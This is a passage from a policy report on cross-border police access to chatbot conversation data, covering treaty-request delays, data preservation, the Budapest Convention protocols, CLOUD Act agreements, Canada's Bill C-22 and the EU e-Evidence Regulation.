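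Time to answer is missing too, although it matters most to an officer with a deadline. Some companies do measure it. Automattic, which owns the blogging service WordPress.com, publishes the median hours it takes to acknowledge requests from EU governments and to answer them in substance. The Digital Services Act requires it to publish these figures. Full answers take much longer than acknowledgments, partly because staff often have to ask the government questions first.

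The same law applies to OpenAI Ireland, which published OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* under it. But the Act's rules on response times concern orders from EU authorities, and an emergency request is not an order, so a company could comply in full without publishing how quickly it answers emergency requests.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will explain how it detects and responds to violence, with supporting data. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, and the promise includes nothing about response times or reasons for refusing police requests.

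## Treaty requests between governments and why they take months

Suppose the police in country B find the knife in the man's bag and arrest him in the car park before his former boss comes out. Nobody is in danger any more, so OpenAI's emergency rule no longer applies. The prosecutor still wants the man's ChatGPT conversations because they may show that he had planned the attack for weeks.

OpenAI's US company sometimes accepts legal process from another country, but only if US law allows the disclosure. If the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers ChatGPT, it doesn't allow OpenAI to disclose content in response to country B's legal process unless country B has a data-access agreement with the United States. Without an agreement, the prosecutor needs a warrant from an American judge. She can't apply for one herself, so her government has to ask the US government under a mutual legal assistance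 treaty (MLAT). A country without such a treaty can send letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one country's court to another's.

### From the prosecutor to an American judge and back

A prosecutor writing a treaty request has to identify the account, name the crime, set out the facts and explain why the conversations probably contain evidence. She is writing for a judge in a legal system she may never have dealt with. At home, she may be able to order a company to hand over data on her signature alone. Staff at the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, the US central authority, told auditors that foreign colleagues often assume American lawyers can do the same. A prosecutor who assumes this leaves out facts the judge will need, and she may not find out for months.

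A foreign police investigator can't send a treaty request straight to Washington. Her country's central authority first checks it against the treaty and may return it for corrections. The route can be longer in a federal country. Hemmadi (2020), in *Canada, U.S. attorneys general discussed law to speed up police access*, describes how a local Canadian force might need to go through the federal police, both countries' justice departments, and state and local authorities in the United States. At each office, the request can wait behind older ones.

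Someone then translates the request and any supporting witness statements into English. Legal terms are hard to translate because two countries rarely define a crime in the same way. If US officials have questions, they send them back through the same central authority, and the answers need translating too.

The Office of International Affairs in the US Department of Justice checks whether a request satisfies the treaty and US law. *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), by the department's inspector general, found that many requests for content do not show probable cause. One employee said that even sophisticated partners often needed at least one more round of questions. Another said that many countries could justify an order for account records but not the warrant they needed for messages. Staff had too little time to train foreign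 prosecutors, so they sent some countries the same questions in case after case.

Since 2009, a US law has let lawyers at the US office that handles foreign requests ask a judge in Washington for a warrant themselves. Before that, they had to find a federal prosecutor in the district that held the evidence, and many of those prosecutors put their own cases first. The office still sends some requests to federal prosecutors in Northern California, where many internet companies are based. That district had a caseload of 331 in 2020, and in 2021 it had one lawyer and one paralegal working full time on these requests. In Washington, one supervisor had to approve every warrant application from the 16 lawyers on the electronic evidence team. In August 2020, the office got permission to appoint a deputy to share the work.

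An FBI agent swears to the facts, and a judge decides whether they amount to probable cause. This is probably the quickest step, since American judges deal with warrant applications every day. The lawyers often ask for a secrecy order as well, because a company like OpenAI otherwise tells the user before it discloses anything. The warning hardly matters if the suspect is already in custody, unless his accomplice is still free. In 2018, the office stopped sending cases to California for a time, partly because the department had changed its rules on secrecy orders.

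**The provider.** OpenAI finds the account and exports what the warrant describes. The warrant or an attached document gives a date for this.

FBI contractors review the records the company has produced and remove anything outside the warrant. A user may have written to ChatGPT every night for a year about his health, his divorce and his former boss, and only the messages about his boss may belong in the prosecutor's file. The review takes longer when there is a lot of material or when few of the contractors read the language.

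The data goes back through both central authorities to the prosecutor. The man probably wrote in her language, so she shouldn't need a translator.

Most of these steps take a few hours or days of work. The process takes months because requests wait between steps, and some return to the start when a fact is missing.

### How long requests take

The best-known figure comes from a group that President Obama appointed to review US surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks. In December 2013, the group reported that treaty requests took about ten months on average and sometimes much longer. That year, Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to criticize the United States for answering too slowly. The Justice Department worried that frustrated governments would stop helping with American cases, and began a reform in 2015.

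The inspector general's audit gives the most detailed figures on what happened next.

| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Foreign requests pending at the Office of International Affairs | About 4,500 |
| 2013 | Average number of cases per lawyer there | 264 |
| Before 2015 | Average time the FBI took to provide results | 12 to 18 months |
| February 2016 | Foreign requests pending | Nearly 6,300 |
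| May 2018 | Foreign requests pending | About 3,800 |
| December 2016 to May 2020 | Average time the FBI took for each item in a request | About 4 months |
| April 2021 | Lawyers on the two teams for foreign requests with more than 150 cases each | 27 of 28 |

In 2013, the office considered 120 to 150 cases a manageable load for one lawyer. It never worked out whether that number still made sense after the reform gave its lawyers more of the court work.

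Pending requests fell between 2016 and 2018, while the office grew from about 100 staff to nearly 150. The inspector general found a moderate link between higher staffing and lower caseloads, though this doesn't prove that hiring caused the drop. The caseload began to climb again in 2018, during a government hiring freeze that ran from January 2017 to April 2019. From April 2018 to September 2020, the office hired 80 people and lost 79. Meanwhile, new requests in fiscal year 2020 were nearly 70 percent higher than in 2014.

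The FBI's four months is a great improvement, but it covers only the FBI's share of the work, not the time country B spent preparing the request or the time the office spent asking questions. The figure is also per account or interview, so a request for several accounts may take longer.

More recent evidence is thinner. In Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit* (2024), former department lawyers described piles of requests that kept growing even in better times. In its *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission*, the Department of Justice told Congress that the office "cannot keep up" with demand and that foreign partners risked longer waits, but it gave no count of pending requests or average time. The department had a reason to stress its workload in a budget request, but the warning fits the audit's earlier findings. It wanted extra staff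 for three new programs, two on fraud and one on the exploitation of children. It also reported replacing the office's 20-year-old case system in 2025. An earlier attempt had cost $3.57 million and failed.

When Britain signed its data-access agreement with the United States in October 2019, its government said that treaty requests often took between six months and two years. Anil Kapoor, a Canadian criminal lawyer, told Hemmadi in 2020 that they could take "months and months—sometimes years".

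The ten-month average is 13 years old and predates the reform. Today's average could be shorter because the FBI is faster, or longer because there are more requests. Nobody outside the Justice Department can tell, but the department could settle the question by publishing the average each year.

### Keeping the data until the warrant arrives

The man's conversations may no longer exist by the time a judge signs the warrant. He or a relative could delete them, and OpenAI warns police that it might not keep records unless they ask it to.

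Section 2703(f) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the SCA, lets a "governmental entity" make a provider preserve existing data for 90 days, and for another 90 if it renews the request. Police don't need a judge's approval and don't have to give a reason. The SCA covers only American governmental entities, so police in country B can't use the section to compel a company. They can ask OpenAI directly to preserve data, since its preservation policy does not exclude foreign police, or use one of the round-the-clock contact networks to ask an American agency to make the request.

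Suppose the police in country B get the conversations preserved on 1 March, the day of the arrest. The first 90 days end on 30 May, and the renewal ends on 28 August. If the treaty request takes ten months, the answer arrives around 1 January, about four months after the data loses its protection.

| | Days after 1 March | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First period ends | 90 | 30 May |
| Second period ends | 180 | 28 August |
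| A third period would end | 270 | 26 November |
| Ten months | 306 | 1 January |
| A fourth period would end | 360 | 24 February |

The gap is a little smaller than this suggests, because preservation has to last only until the provider receives the warrant, after which the FBI has its own copy. If review and return take the last three months, the warrant reaches OpenAI around 1 October, still more than a month after the second preservation period ends. A request that takes two years would need several more renewals.

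It is unclear whether police can insist on those renewals. Section 2703(f) provides for "an additional 90-day period", which could mean one extension or one for each new request, and OpenAI promises only one. Article 29 of the Budapest Convention helps, because it requires a country that has preserved data for another to keep it preserved until it has decided on the request for the data itself. The US government therefore has a duty to find a way to keep the conversations, but an officer in country B has to know about that duty and track when the preservation expires.

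Preservation can also invade the privacy of a user who has done nothing wrong, since a company may copy a year of private conversations before police have any real evidence against him. Police risk the user finding out about the request. OpenAI, for example, says it may notify users of a preservation request "when circumstances warrant". The copy includes only messages written before the company makes it, so if a suspect is still free and keeps writing, police need a new request to preserve his later messages.

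### Urgent requests under existing treaties

A central authority can put an urgent request at the front of the queue. The Budapest Convention also lets countries send urgent requests by email and confirm them formally afterwards. These measures remove much of the waiting, but US authorities still need a complete set of facts, an agent's sworn statement and a judge's approval.

In May 2024, gunmen in France killed two prison officers to free Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker on his way back from court. The Department of Justice reports that its Office of International Affairs carried out dozens of French requests covering more than 175 electronic accounts. Police caught Amra in Romania in February 2025. The department doesn't give the time each request took, but the help evidently arrived while he was still on the run. Few cases get this much attention from two governments, and the search still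 took nine months.

When someone may die tomorrow, it is usually quicker for the FBI to make its own emergency request to the company and forward the messages than to use the treaty process.

### The Second Additional Protocol

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention is a treaty that would make cross-border help in emergencies routine. It defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, and Articles 9 and 10 set out two procedures for responding to one.

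Article 9 doesn't require a treaty request. In the version of the case where the man is missing and his sister has seen the knife, the officer in country B would go to her country's round-the-clock contact point. That office would call its American counterpart, which would ask OpenAI for the data and send it back. The request must identify the company, the crime under investigation and the data sought, and explain the emergency and how the data relates to it. It can cover content as well as account records.

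Article 9 should fit US law fairly well, because the data would go to an American agency first. But it only requires countries to enable providers to disclose data, so a country doesn't have to force a provider that refuses. The protocol also applies only to criminal investigations, so police looking for a suicidal teenager couldn't rely on it unless they suspected a crime.

Article 10 speeds up ordinary treaty requests in emergencies. Each country must have someone available day and night, accept requests electronically and answer them "on a rapidly expedited basis". The usual legal conditions remain, so a request for chats held in the United States would still need a warrant. Article 10 is therefore most useful when a company has refused to help voluntarily and there are still a few days left to act.

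Countries can choose where these requests arrive. According to the *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Hungary wants them sent to a police cooperation center, with a copy to its prosecutor general. Costa Rica also accepts them at its round-the-clock contact point, with a copy to its central authority. Both arrangements get requests to on-duty staff while keeping the legal authorities informed.

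The Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and in November 2026 the Council of Europe counted four among the 52 countries that had signed. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, Hungary in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April 2026.

Moldova may become the fifth country to ratify the protocol. Its parliament has approved it, according to the state news agency Moldpres (*Republica Moldova va beneficia de acces mai rapid la probe electronice*), but Moldova still has to deposit its ratification with the Council of Europe. If it does so in December 2026, the protocol will take effect on 1 April 2027.

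Even then, it will bind only the countries that have ratified it. The United States signed on the first day, in May 2022, but has not ratified. Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company, has not signed, and neither has South Korea. Articles 9 and 10 will change little for chatbot users' data until the countries where the companies are based join.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a newer and potentially much wider treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 72 countries signed it then, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. By December 2026 the number had reached 96, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, but the United States had not signed.

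The convention has no procedure as detailed as the one in Article 9 of the protocol. Article 41 creates another round-the-clock network of contact points, which can help provide electronic data "to avert an emergency", but only as far as each country's own law allows. Under Article 40, countries may make urgent requests orally if both agree, and confirm them in writing. Article 42 covers preserving data for at least 60 days. Even if the United States joined, an American company's obligations under the SCA would stay the same unless Congress changed that law.

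The treaty also covers evidence of any "serious crime", which it defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Attempted murder would qualify in practically every country, but a threat typed to a chatbot might not.

The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the United Nations. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, none of which is home to a major chatbot provider.

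Some governments want to expand the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Russian draft that would cover many more crimes, including "extremism", and extend electronic surveillance and online undercover work. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offenses. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate. Anjum and Abdalla object that governments are expanding a treaty they have never used and have not agreed on what part outside groups may play in its meetings. Governments that distrust each other's requests may be slower to ratify the parts that would help in an emergency.

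### What the slow route protects

A treaty request goes through checks that a phone call from an officer to a company does not. An American judge with no stake in the foreign case reads the evidence before anyone sees the messages. The FBI's review keeps unrelated conversations out of the foreign file. The request also passes through a government office, where officials who know the other country can ask why it wants the data.

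Many treaties also let a government refuse a request that concerns a political offense or would harm its own security. The 2009 US law adds a form of dual criminality, the rule that conduct must be a crime in both countries. A judge may issue a search warrant for a foreign case only if the same conduct in the United States could bring more than a year in prison. This would stop a government from getting the chats of someone who insulted its president, which is not a crime in the United States, but it would not protect a dissident whom that government falsely accused of fraud unless someone noticed the charge was a pretext.

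Michael Bryant, then head of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, told Hemmadi that the slowness discourages "fishing expeditions", in which police ask for data to see what turns up. He is partly right, because a detective won't spend months on a weak hunch. But delay also discourages a detective with a strong case and a small budget, while a determined government with plenty of lawyers can wait. Review by a judge is a better filter because the judge looks at the evidence.

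The case against the treaty route is strongest when the United States has little connection to the crime. If the suspect, victim and crime scene are all in another country, a court there may already have approved the search, and the American steps then mostly repeat that work under a different standard. A country that thinks this unreasonable has other options, some of them worse for users, such as requiring companies to store data locally or threatening their employees.

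Delay can also weaken the safeguards in the treaty process. A detective who expects to wait ten months for a warrant has a strong reason to describe the case as an emergency, which leaves the company to decide without a judge. OpenAI can tell her to use the treaty instead, but that is hard to say to an officer who may be right about the danger.

Much of the ten months is spent waiting, so the Justice Department could answer faster and still keep the judge, the review and the right of refusal if it hired more lawyers and taught foreign prosecutors to write complete requests. The inspector general recommended a staffing plan for the office and suggested a website of guidance for foreign authorities. Neither would produce a warrant by the next day, because someone must still write down the facts, translate them and persuade a judge.

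## The CLOUD Act and bilateral data-access agreements

Suppose country B is Britain, which has a data-access agreement with the United States. The prosecutor who wants the man's ChatGPT conversations can then use an order from a British judge, and OpenAI may obey it without an American judge reading it. Australia has a similar agreement. Canada has been negotiating one since 2022, but a Canadian surveillance bill has complicated the talks.

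### Two laws in one act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 helps American investigators in one section and foreign investigators in another.

Section 2713 of title 18 is the part of the CLOUD Act that covers US legal process. It requires a provider that receives such process to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over a customer's emails stored in Ireland. The section doesn't lower the standard of proof, so a detective in Chicago still needs a warrant for a user's chats, but the provider can't refuse on the ground that its servers are in Sweden. Foreign police can't use section 2713 themselves, and it helps them only when the US government is carrying out their treaty request and the data is abroad.

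Section 2523, the half of the CLOUD Act that matters to foreign police, sets the terms on which a country can make an agreement with the United States that lets its authorities send orders directly to American companies. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) normally bars those companies from giving content to a foreign government, but the ban does not apply to orders made under an agreement.

Lifting the ban doesn't compel the company to produce the data, because under section 2523 any duty to do so comes only from the law of the country that issued the order. Salgado, who was Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, points out in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (2025) that some providers may therefore decline, which leaves the treaty route as a fallback.

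### The conditions

The US attorney general, with the agreement of the secretary of state, must first certify to Congress that the other country's law gives "robust" protection to privacy and civil liberties. Section 2523 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lists the factors, including respect for free expression, fair trials, a ban on torture, and effective oversight of the agencies that will request data. No court can review the certification.

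Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement, but only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so an agreement the president wants is hard to stop. The attorney general must review the certification every five years and, when renewing it, report to Congress on how the agreement has worked.

Each order must also meet conditions. The table lists them with the British terms, taken from the Justice Department's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019), and shows how they apply to the man in the car park.

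| Section 2523 | The UK agreement | The man with the knife |
|---|---|---|
| The order must concern serious crime | The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years | A threat to kill carries up to ten years in England, and carrying a knife in public up to four |
| The order must have a specific target | It must name a person, account, address, device or other identifier | His email address is enough. "Everyone who asked about car parks" is not |
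| The order must rest on "articulable and credible facts" | Same wording | His sister saw the knife and knows whom he blames |
| An independent authority must review or oversee the order | A court, judge, magistrate or other independent authority, before or during enforcement | A British judge approves it |
| The order may not target Americans | This covers US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States | If he is an American living in Leeds, the police need another route |

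The "articulable and credible facts" standard is lower than probable cause, so British police may be able to read a user's conversations on evidence that would not get an American detective a warrant. Congress accepted this because the people targeted are neither Americans nor in the United States.

Britain also may not issue an order at the request of the US government, which stops American agencies from using British police to avoid US warrant rules. An agreement can't require companies to be able to decrypt data or forbid them to decrypt it. The United States can declare that the agreement doesn't apply to a particular order.

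If courts decide that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots, Britain could send OpenAI an order without invoking the US-UK agreement, and the agreement's protections for Americans wouldn't apply to that order.

### A British order from start to finish

After the arrest, the detective asks a Crown Court judge for an overseas production order, which a 2019 British law created for data held by companies abroad. The judge must be satisfied that the conversations are likely to be of substantial value to the case and that obtaining them is in the public interest.

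The detective can't send the order to OpenAI herself. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, British police must go through the Investigatory Powers Unit at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The unit checks that the order meets the agreement's terms and certifies this in writing. It then sends OpenAI the order, along with a notice that it is invoking the agreement and the name of an official who can answer questions.

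The 2019 law normally gives the company seven days to comply, though the judge can set a different period. If OpenAI thinks the man may be an American, it can object first to the Home Office and then to the US Justice Department. Otherwise, it sends the conversations to the Home Office unit, which passes them to the detective. British officials must set aside or delete any irrelevant material, unless they need it to prevent death or serious harm.

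The order avoids the questions from Washington and the queue behind other countries' requests, which slow a treaty request most.

Under Article 10 of the agreement, British authorities can demand account records (a user's name, address, session times and IP address) directly from the company for any crime, not only a serious one. They can also have data preserved. In letters attached to the agreement, both governments read the US preservation law as allowing only one extension, which supports the limit OpenAI applies.

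### Emergencies under the agreements

The UK agreement has no special procedure for emergencies, such as a missing person. Article 11 leaves "emergency disclosures" unaffected, so a British officer can still send OpenAI an emergency request, as she could before the agreement took effect in 2022. The Stored Communications Act still allows the company to answer with account records but not messages.

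The agreement gives her a lawful way to demand the messages that night, if she can get an order in time. British law lets a minister issue an urgent interception warrant before one of the senior judges who oversee such warrants has approved it, but the judge must review it within three working days. Only a few agencies can apply, so a local force would have to go through one of them, such as the National Crime Agency. The Home Office must also certify an urgent order before sending it, and the agreement sets no deadline for that step.

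She can get a demand for account records approved faster. Police approve the most urgent applications for this kind of data themselves, and staff at IPCO, the British watchdog for surveillance powers, aim to decide the next most urgent within six working hours (*Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024*, 2025). Unlike an emergency request, an authorized demand legally obliges the company to answer under British law. But it has to concern a crime, so it wouldn't help to find a suicidal teenager.

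One of the agreement's privacy rules could slow the response to an emergency. If the man takes a ferry to France, British police must get US consent before passing his conversations to French police. They could still tell French police what his sister saw.

The Australian agreement, signed in December 2021 and in force since January 2024, follows the same model. It uses the same three-year definition of serious crime, and Australian police can send emergency requests outside the agreement. Australian law also lets agencies apply for some orders by telephone in urgent cases.

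### How the British have used theirs

The Justice Department reported to Congress on the UK agreement in November 2024. Salgado's summary gives the totals for roughly the agreement's first two years, from October 2022 to October 2024.

| | British orders to US companies | US orders to British companies |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 20,142 | 63 |
| Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, mostly for interception | 20,105 | Not applicable |
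| For stored data | 37 overseas production orders | 62 |

Britain sent about 27 orders a day, but fewer than two a month were overseas production orders of the kind in the example. Most of the rest let investigators follow a suspect's messages as he sent them, which a treaty request can't do. These orders have produced a great deal of intelligence, but British courts generally don't admit intercepted messages as evidence, so prosecutors have still needed stored data from other sources. The report also found that Britain sent as many treaty requests as before, perhaps partly for this reason, so the agreement has not shortened the American queue for those requests.

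The figures most relevant to emergencies are from the first half of 2024, when the agreement helped to identify 41 threats to life and another 100 threats of harm. If the orders were spread evenly over the two years, that is one threat to life for about every 120 orders. British authorities reported these figures, and there is no way to tell how many of the threats police would have discovered anyway. But identifying even a fraction of the 41 threats to life in six months would be valuable.

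IPCO inspected every British agency that uses the agreement and found high levels of compliance, but it was less satisfied with how much stored data companies returned. Some American companies hold only a contact list, while others return "large amounts of content going back several years". Investigators who wanted a suspect's messages from the coming months might also receive those from the past decade. IPCO thought MI5, the domestic security service, had paid too little attention to this, and it now requires agencies to state the period of stored data they want. The problem could easily be worse with chatbots, because one account may hold years of someone's questions about their health and marriage.

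In August 2026, Salgado was still using the October 2024 total. The first comparable report on the Australian agreement may come soon. The Justice Department sent Congress its materials on that agreement on 22 December 2021, so the five-year review is due around the end of 2026, and a renewal would require a report on how the agreement has worked.

### Why police still need the referral

In the first version of the case, the man types his threat and only OpenAI knows about it. A data-access agreement does not help the police in his town, because they have no account to name and no facts to put before a judge.

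OpenAI can't use the agreement to tell the foreign police either, because it hasn't received an order to answer. It still has to send the message through the FBI.

The agreement becomes useful once the FBI has passed on the threat. British police then have a specific account and a reason to seek its data, so they can order the provider to disclose the man's other conversations to find out whether he has an accomplice or a second target.

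A data-access agreement with the United States would not have changed the outcome of the Tumbler Ridge case, because Canadian police had no reason in June 2025 to ask OpenAI about a teenager in a small town.

Congress could fairly easily close this gap for the few countries that have agreements by letting providers send emergency reports, including messages, directly to their police. The attorney general has already certified those countries' laws, so the risk of a company handing a dissident's chats to a repressive government would be much smaller than if Congress opened the emergency exception to police in every country.

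### The case for a Canadian agreement

Canadian police can usually get content from an American company only through a treaty request. *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (Salgado, 2026), a Lawfare article, puts the wait at roughly three to six months. Canada's intelligence service can't use the treaty at all. Both the RCMP and the intelligence service told a committee of parliamentarians that they wanted a CLOUD Act agreement, and the committee recommended making it a priority.

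Salgado thinks an agreement would help Canadian investigators more than any new surveillance power. He relies heavily on the British experience, which the Home Office calls "transformative". The Home Office has reason to praise an agreement it negotiated, but the total of 20,142 orders suggests that the agencies probably found them useful.

His main worry is Bill C-22, the Canadian government's Lawful Access Act. He argues that it would put an agreement out of reach.

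### Bill C-22

Part 1 of the bill gives police new investigative powers. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) reports that it allows a company to be compelled to identify a subscriber on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than before. Part 2 lets the government require "electronic service providers" to build and maintain surveillance capabilities. The term covers foreign companies that offer services in Canada, so it probably includes chatbot companies. The government can also require some providers to keep metadata, such as who connected, when and from where. The text that the House of Commons passed caps this retention at six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026).

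Parts of the bill could help in an emergency, whatever happens to the agreement. If a referral reached Canadian police eight days late, as one did in South Korea, the internet company would be more likely to still have the connection records, and police would need less evidence to get the customer's name. The drawback is that companies would keep such records on millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

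The House passed the bill on 18 June 2026, completing the committee's review, the report stage and the final vote in one day. According to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026), the Senate's national security committee finished its review on 25 November with 11 amendments, eight of which the government supported. The government opposed the most important one, which would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is "necessary and proportionate". Police groups had also argued against that test.

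Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the full Senate passed the amended bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6. The bill then went back to the House, which must accept the Senate's changes or send its own answer before the bill can become law. Bill C-34, the separate proposal on when chatbot companies should call the police, is at a much earlier stage.

Salgado had asked Parliament for three repairs, and the Senate made little progress on them.

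| What Salgado wanted | What the Senate did |
|---|---|
| A ban on orders that weaken a service's security | It tightened the definition of a "systemic vulnerability", which companies may refuse to create, but rejected explicit protection for encryption by 49 votes to 13 |
| An end to secret ministerial orders, or a judge's approval for each one | It added the "necessary and proportionate" test |
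| No blanket retention of metadata | It kept retention. A committee motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie |

### Would the bill sink the agreement?

Salgado's evidence is mostly about Britain. In early 2025, the press reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted backups readable. Members of Congress from both parties protested, and some questioned whether Britain still qualified for its CLOUD Act agreement. In May 2026, with the British episode in mind, senior members of Congress wrote to Canada's public safety minister and warned that Bill C-22 would jeopardize an agreement with Canada. Senator Ron Wyden separately asked the Trump administration to insist on "ironclad" prohibitions in any such agreement.

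Britain's experience also suggests that the power to issue such orders does not rule out an agreement. The US attorney general certified Britain in 2019 and again in 2024, although Britain has had that power since a 2016 law. The agreement is still in force after the dispute over Apple. Canada is in a weaker position, because an administration that would hesitate to cancel a working agreement can decline to sign a new one. Salgado is probably right that Part 2 makes a deal harder, but the evidence does not support calling it "out of reach."

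*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reports Public Safety Canada's reply that the bill requires no backdoors and that companies may decline a requirement that would create a systemic vulnerability. The definition of systemic vulnerability leaves out risks that affect only the people named in a warrant. Salgado objects that a tool built to break one user's security can be reused against everyone else.

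### Objections to the agreement itself

Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies surveillance and human rights, oppose the deal that Salgado wants to save, and they see the bill differently. In an article summarized in Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026), Kate Robertson argued that the bill would "move the ball up the field towards a CLOUD Act agreement". She and Salgado can both be right, because Part 1 would prepare Canadian law for sharing data with other countries, while Part 2 alarms the Americans whose approval Canada needs.

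*Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind*, by Khoo and Robertson, is the Citizen Lab's fullest case against a CLOUD Act agreement between the two countries. They object that American police could demand data from companies in Canada without a Canadian judge's approval. Canada's Supreme Court protects some information, including IP addresses, that US law leaves open to police, so under an agreement American officers could get data from a Canadian company that Canadian officers would need a judge's permission to see.

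The usual reply is that American police couldn't target anyone in Canada. The British agreement bars them from targeting anyone located in Britain. If Canada got the same term, their requests to Canadian companies would mostly concern people in the United States or third countries. That answers much of the objection, but a Canadian's messages to a suspect in Ohio would still end up in an American file, as Khoo points out in the magazine Policy Options.

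Khoo also warns there about reverse warrants, which police use to have a company identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase or was in a certain place. This objection is weaker because the British agreement requires orders to target specific accounts, which a search for unknown people can't do. A Canadian agreement would probably include the same rule, since section 2523 requires foreign orders to specify an identifier.

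Defining a serious crime is a harder problem. Khoo and Robertson note that providing an abortion in Mississippi can bring ten years in prison, so it would pass the three-year test. A Canadian company that runs a health app could receive an order for data about a woman in Mississippi in a case involving something that is legal in Canada. Canada could ask for a veto over the use of its data in abortion cases, or an outright ban, much as Britain obtained a promise that American prosecutors would ask its permission before using British data in a death penalty case. Whether Canada succeeded would depend on its bargaining power, which is weaker now than when the talks began.

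They are also right that the person concerned has no remedy. The US-UK agreement expressly creates no rights for private individuals, so only the company can object, and it has little reason to spend money defending a stranger. A requirement to tell users after an investigation ends would help, and neither government would lose much by agreeing to it.

American authorities have so far sent few orders to Britain, 63 in two years. Canada may receive more, since it shares a long border with the United States and many companies serve customers in both countries. Even so, Canadian police would almost certainly send more orders to American companies than Canadian companies would receive from the United States. Because Canadians mostly use American chatbots, this is the strongest argument for a deal, provided that Canada can get the safeguards in writing. The text remains secret, so outsiders can't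 easily judge whether it will.

### The British renewal and the European talks

The attorney general certified the British agreement in November 2019, and the Justice Department renewed the certification in November 2024. The department told Congress that British law gave "robust" protections, shortly before the Apple order became public. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the department to re-examine that finding, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The next five-year review is due in 2029.

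The agreement itself took effect on 3 October 2022 for five years, so it will expire sooner, in October 2027, unless the two governments extend it by exchanging diplomatic notes. Either government can also end it on one month's notice. An extension needs no vote in Congress, but a change to the terms would start a new 90-day review there. If members of Congress want a ban on orders like the one to Apple, their best chance to press for it is before October 2027.

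The European Union and the United States have no CLOUD Act agreement yet. They issued a joint statement on negotiations in September 2019 and announced in March 2023 that they were resuming them. The Justice Department's *CLOUD Act Resources* page lists nothing newer on the EU and has agreement texts only for Britain and Australia.

This is difficult partly because Congress wrote section 2523 for agreements with a single government and legal system. An agreement with the whole EU would require the attorney general to vouch for 27 sets of courts and police, including some whose independence the EU itself has questioned. Separate agreements with the countries that easily qualify would divide the EU, which the European Commission wants to avoid. The delay matters less for ChatGPT, whose European users have a contract with an Irish company, than for smaller American chatbot companies with no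 European subsidiary. The delay also leaves American police without a direct way to send orders to European companies such as Mistral.

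## European orders sent directly to providers

If country B is Germany, the man with the knife gets ChatGPT from OpenAI's Irish company, and German authorities can order that company to produce data without going through the Irish government. They have had this power since 18 August 2026 under the e-Evidence Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1543*, 2023), which binds every EU country except Denmark. The company has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency.

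The change matters most in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European subsidiaries, as The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) noted the day before the rules took effect. Most EU countries could already get evidence from one another through the European Investigation Order, a 2014 procedure that normally takes up to 120 days, but Ireland had stayed out of it. So German police, for example, needed a treaty request to get evidence from an Irish company, much as they would from an American one.

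### What authorities can order

Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) describe two kinds of order. A production order makes a company hand over data. A preservation order makes it keep the data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30, while the authorities prepare a request. If they confirm within that time that they have issued the request, the company must keep the data until the request arrives. This avoids the gap in preservation that can open during a treaty request to the United States.

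The authorities send a standard certificate to the company's addressee in the EU, which is an establishment the company has designated or, if it has none in the EU, a representative it has appointed. The order applies wherever the data is stored. Unlike most British orders to American companies, a European order covers only what the company holds when the certificate arrives, so police need another order for anything the user writes later.

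The Regulation divides what this report calls account records into three groups and sets different rules for them.

| Data | Example | Who must approve | For which crimes | Can approval come afterwards in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Name, email address, phone number, payment details | A judge or prosecutor | Any | Yes |
| IP addresses and times, used only to identify a user | The connection behind an anonymous threat | A judge or prosecutor | Any | Yes |
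| Other traffic data | IP addresses that show where a known user has been | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some others | No |
| Content | The conversations | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some others | No |
| Any data, for preservation only | A copy of the whole account | A judge or prosecutor | Any | Yes |

The other crimes include terrorism and, when someone commits them through a computer system, child sexual abuse and hacking.

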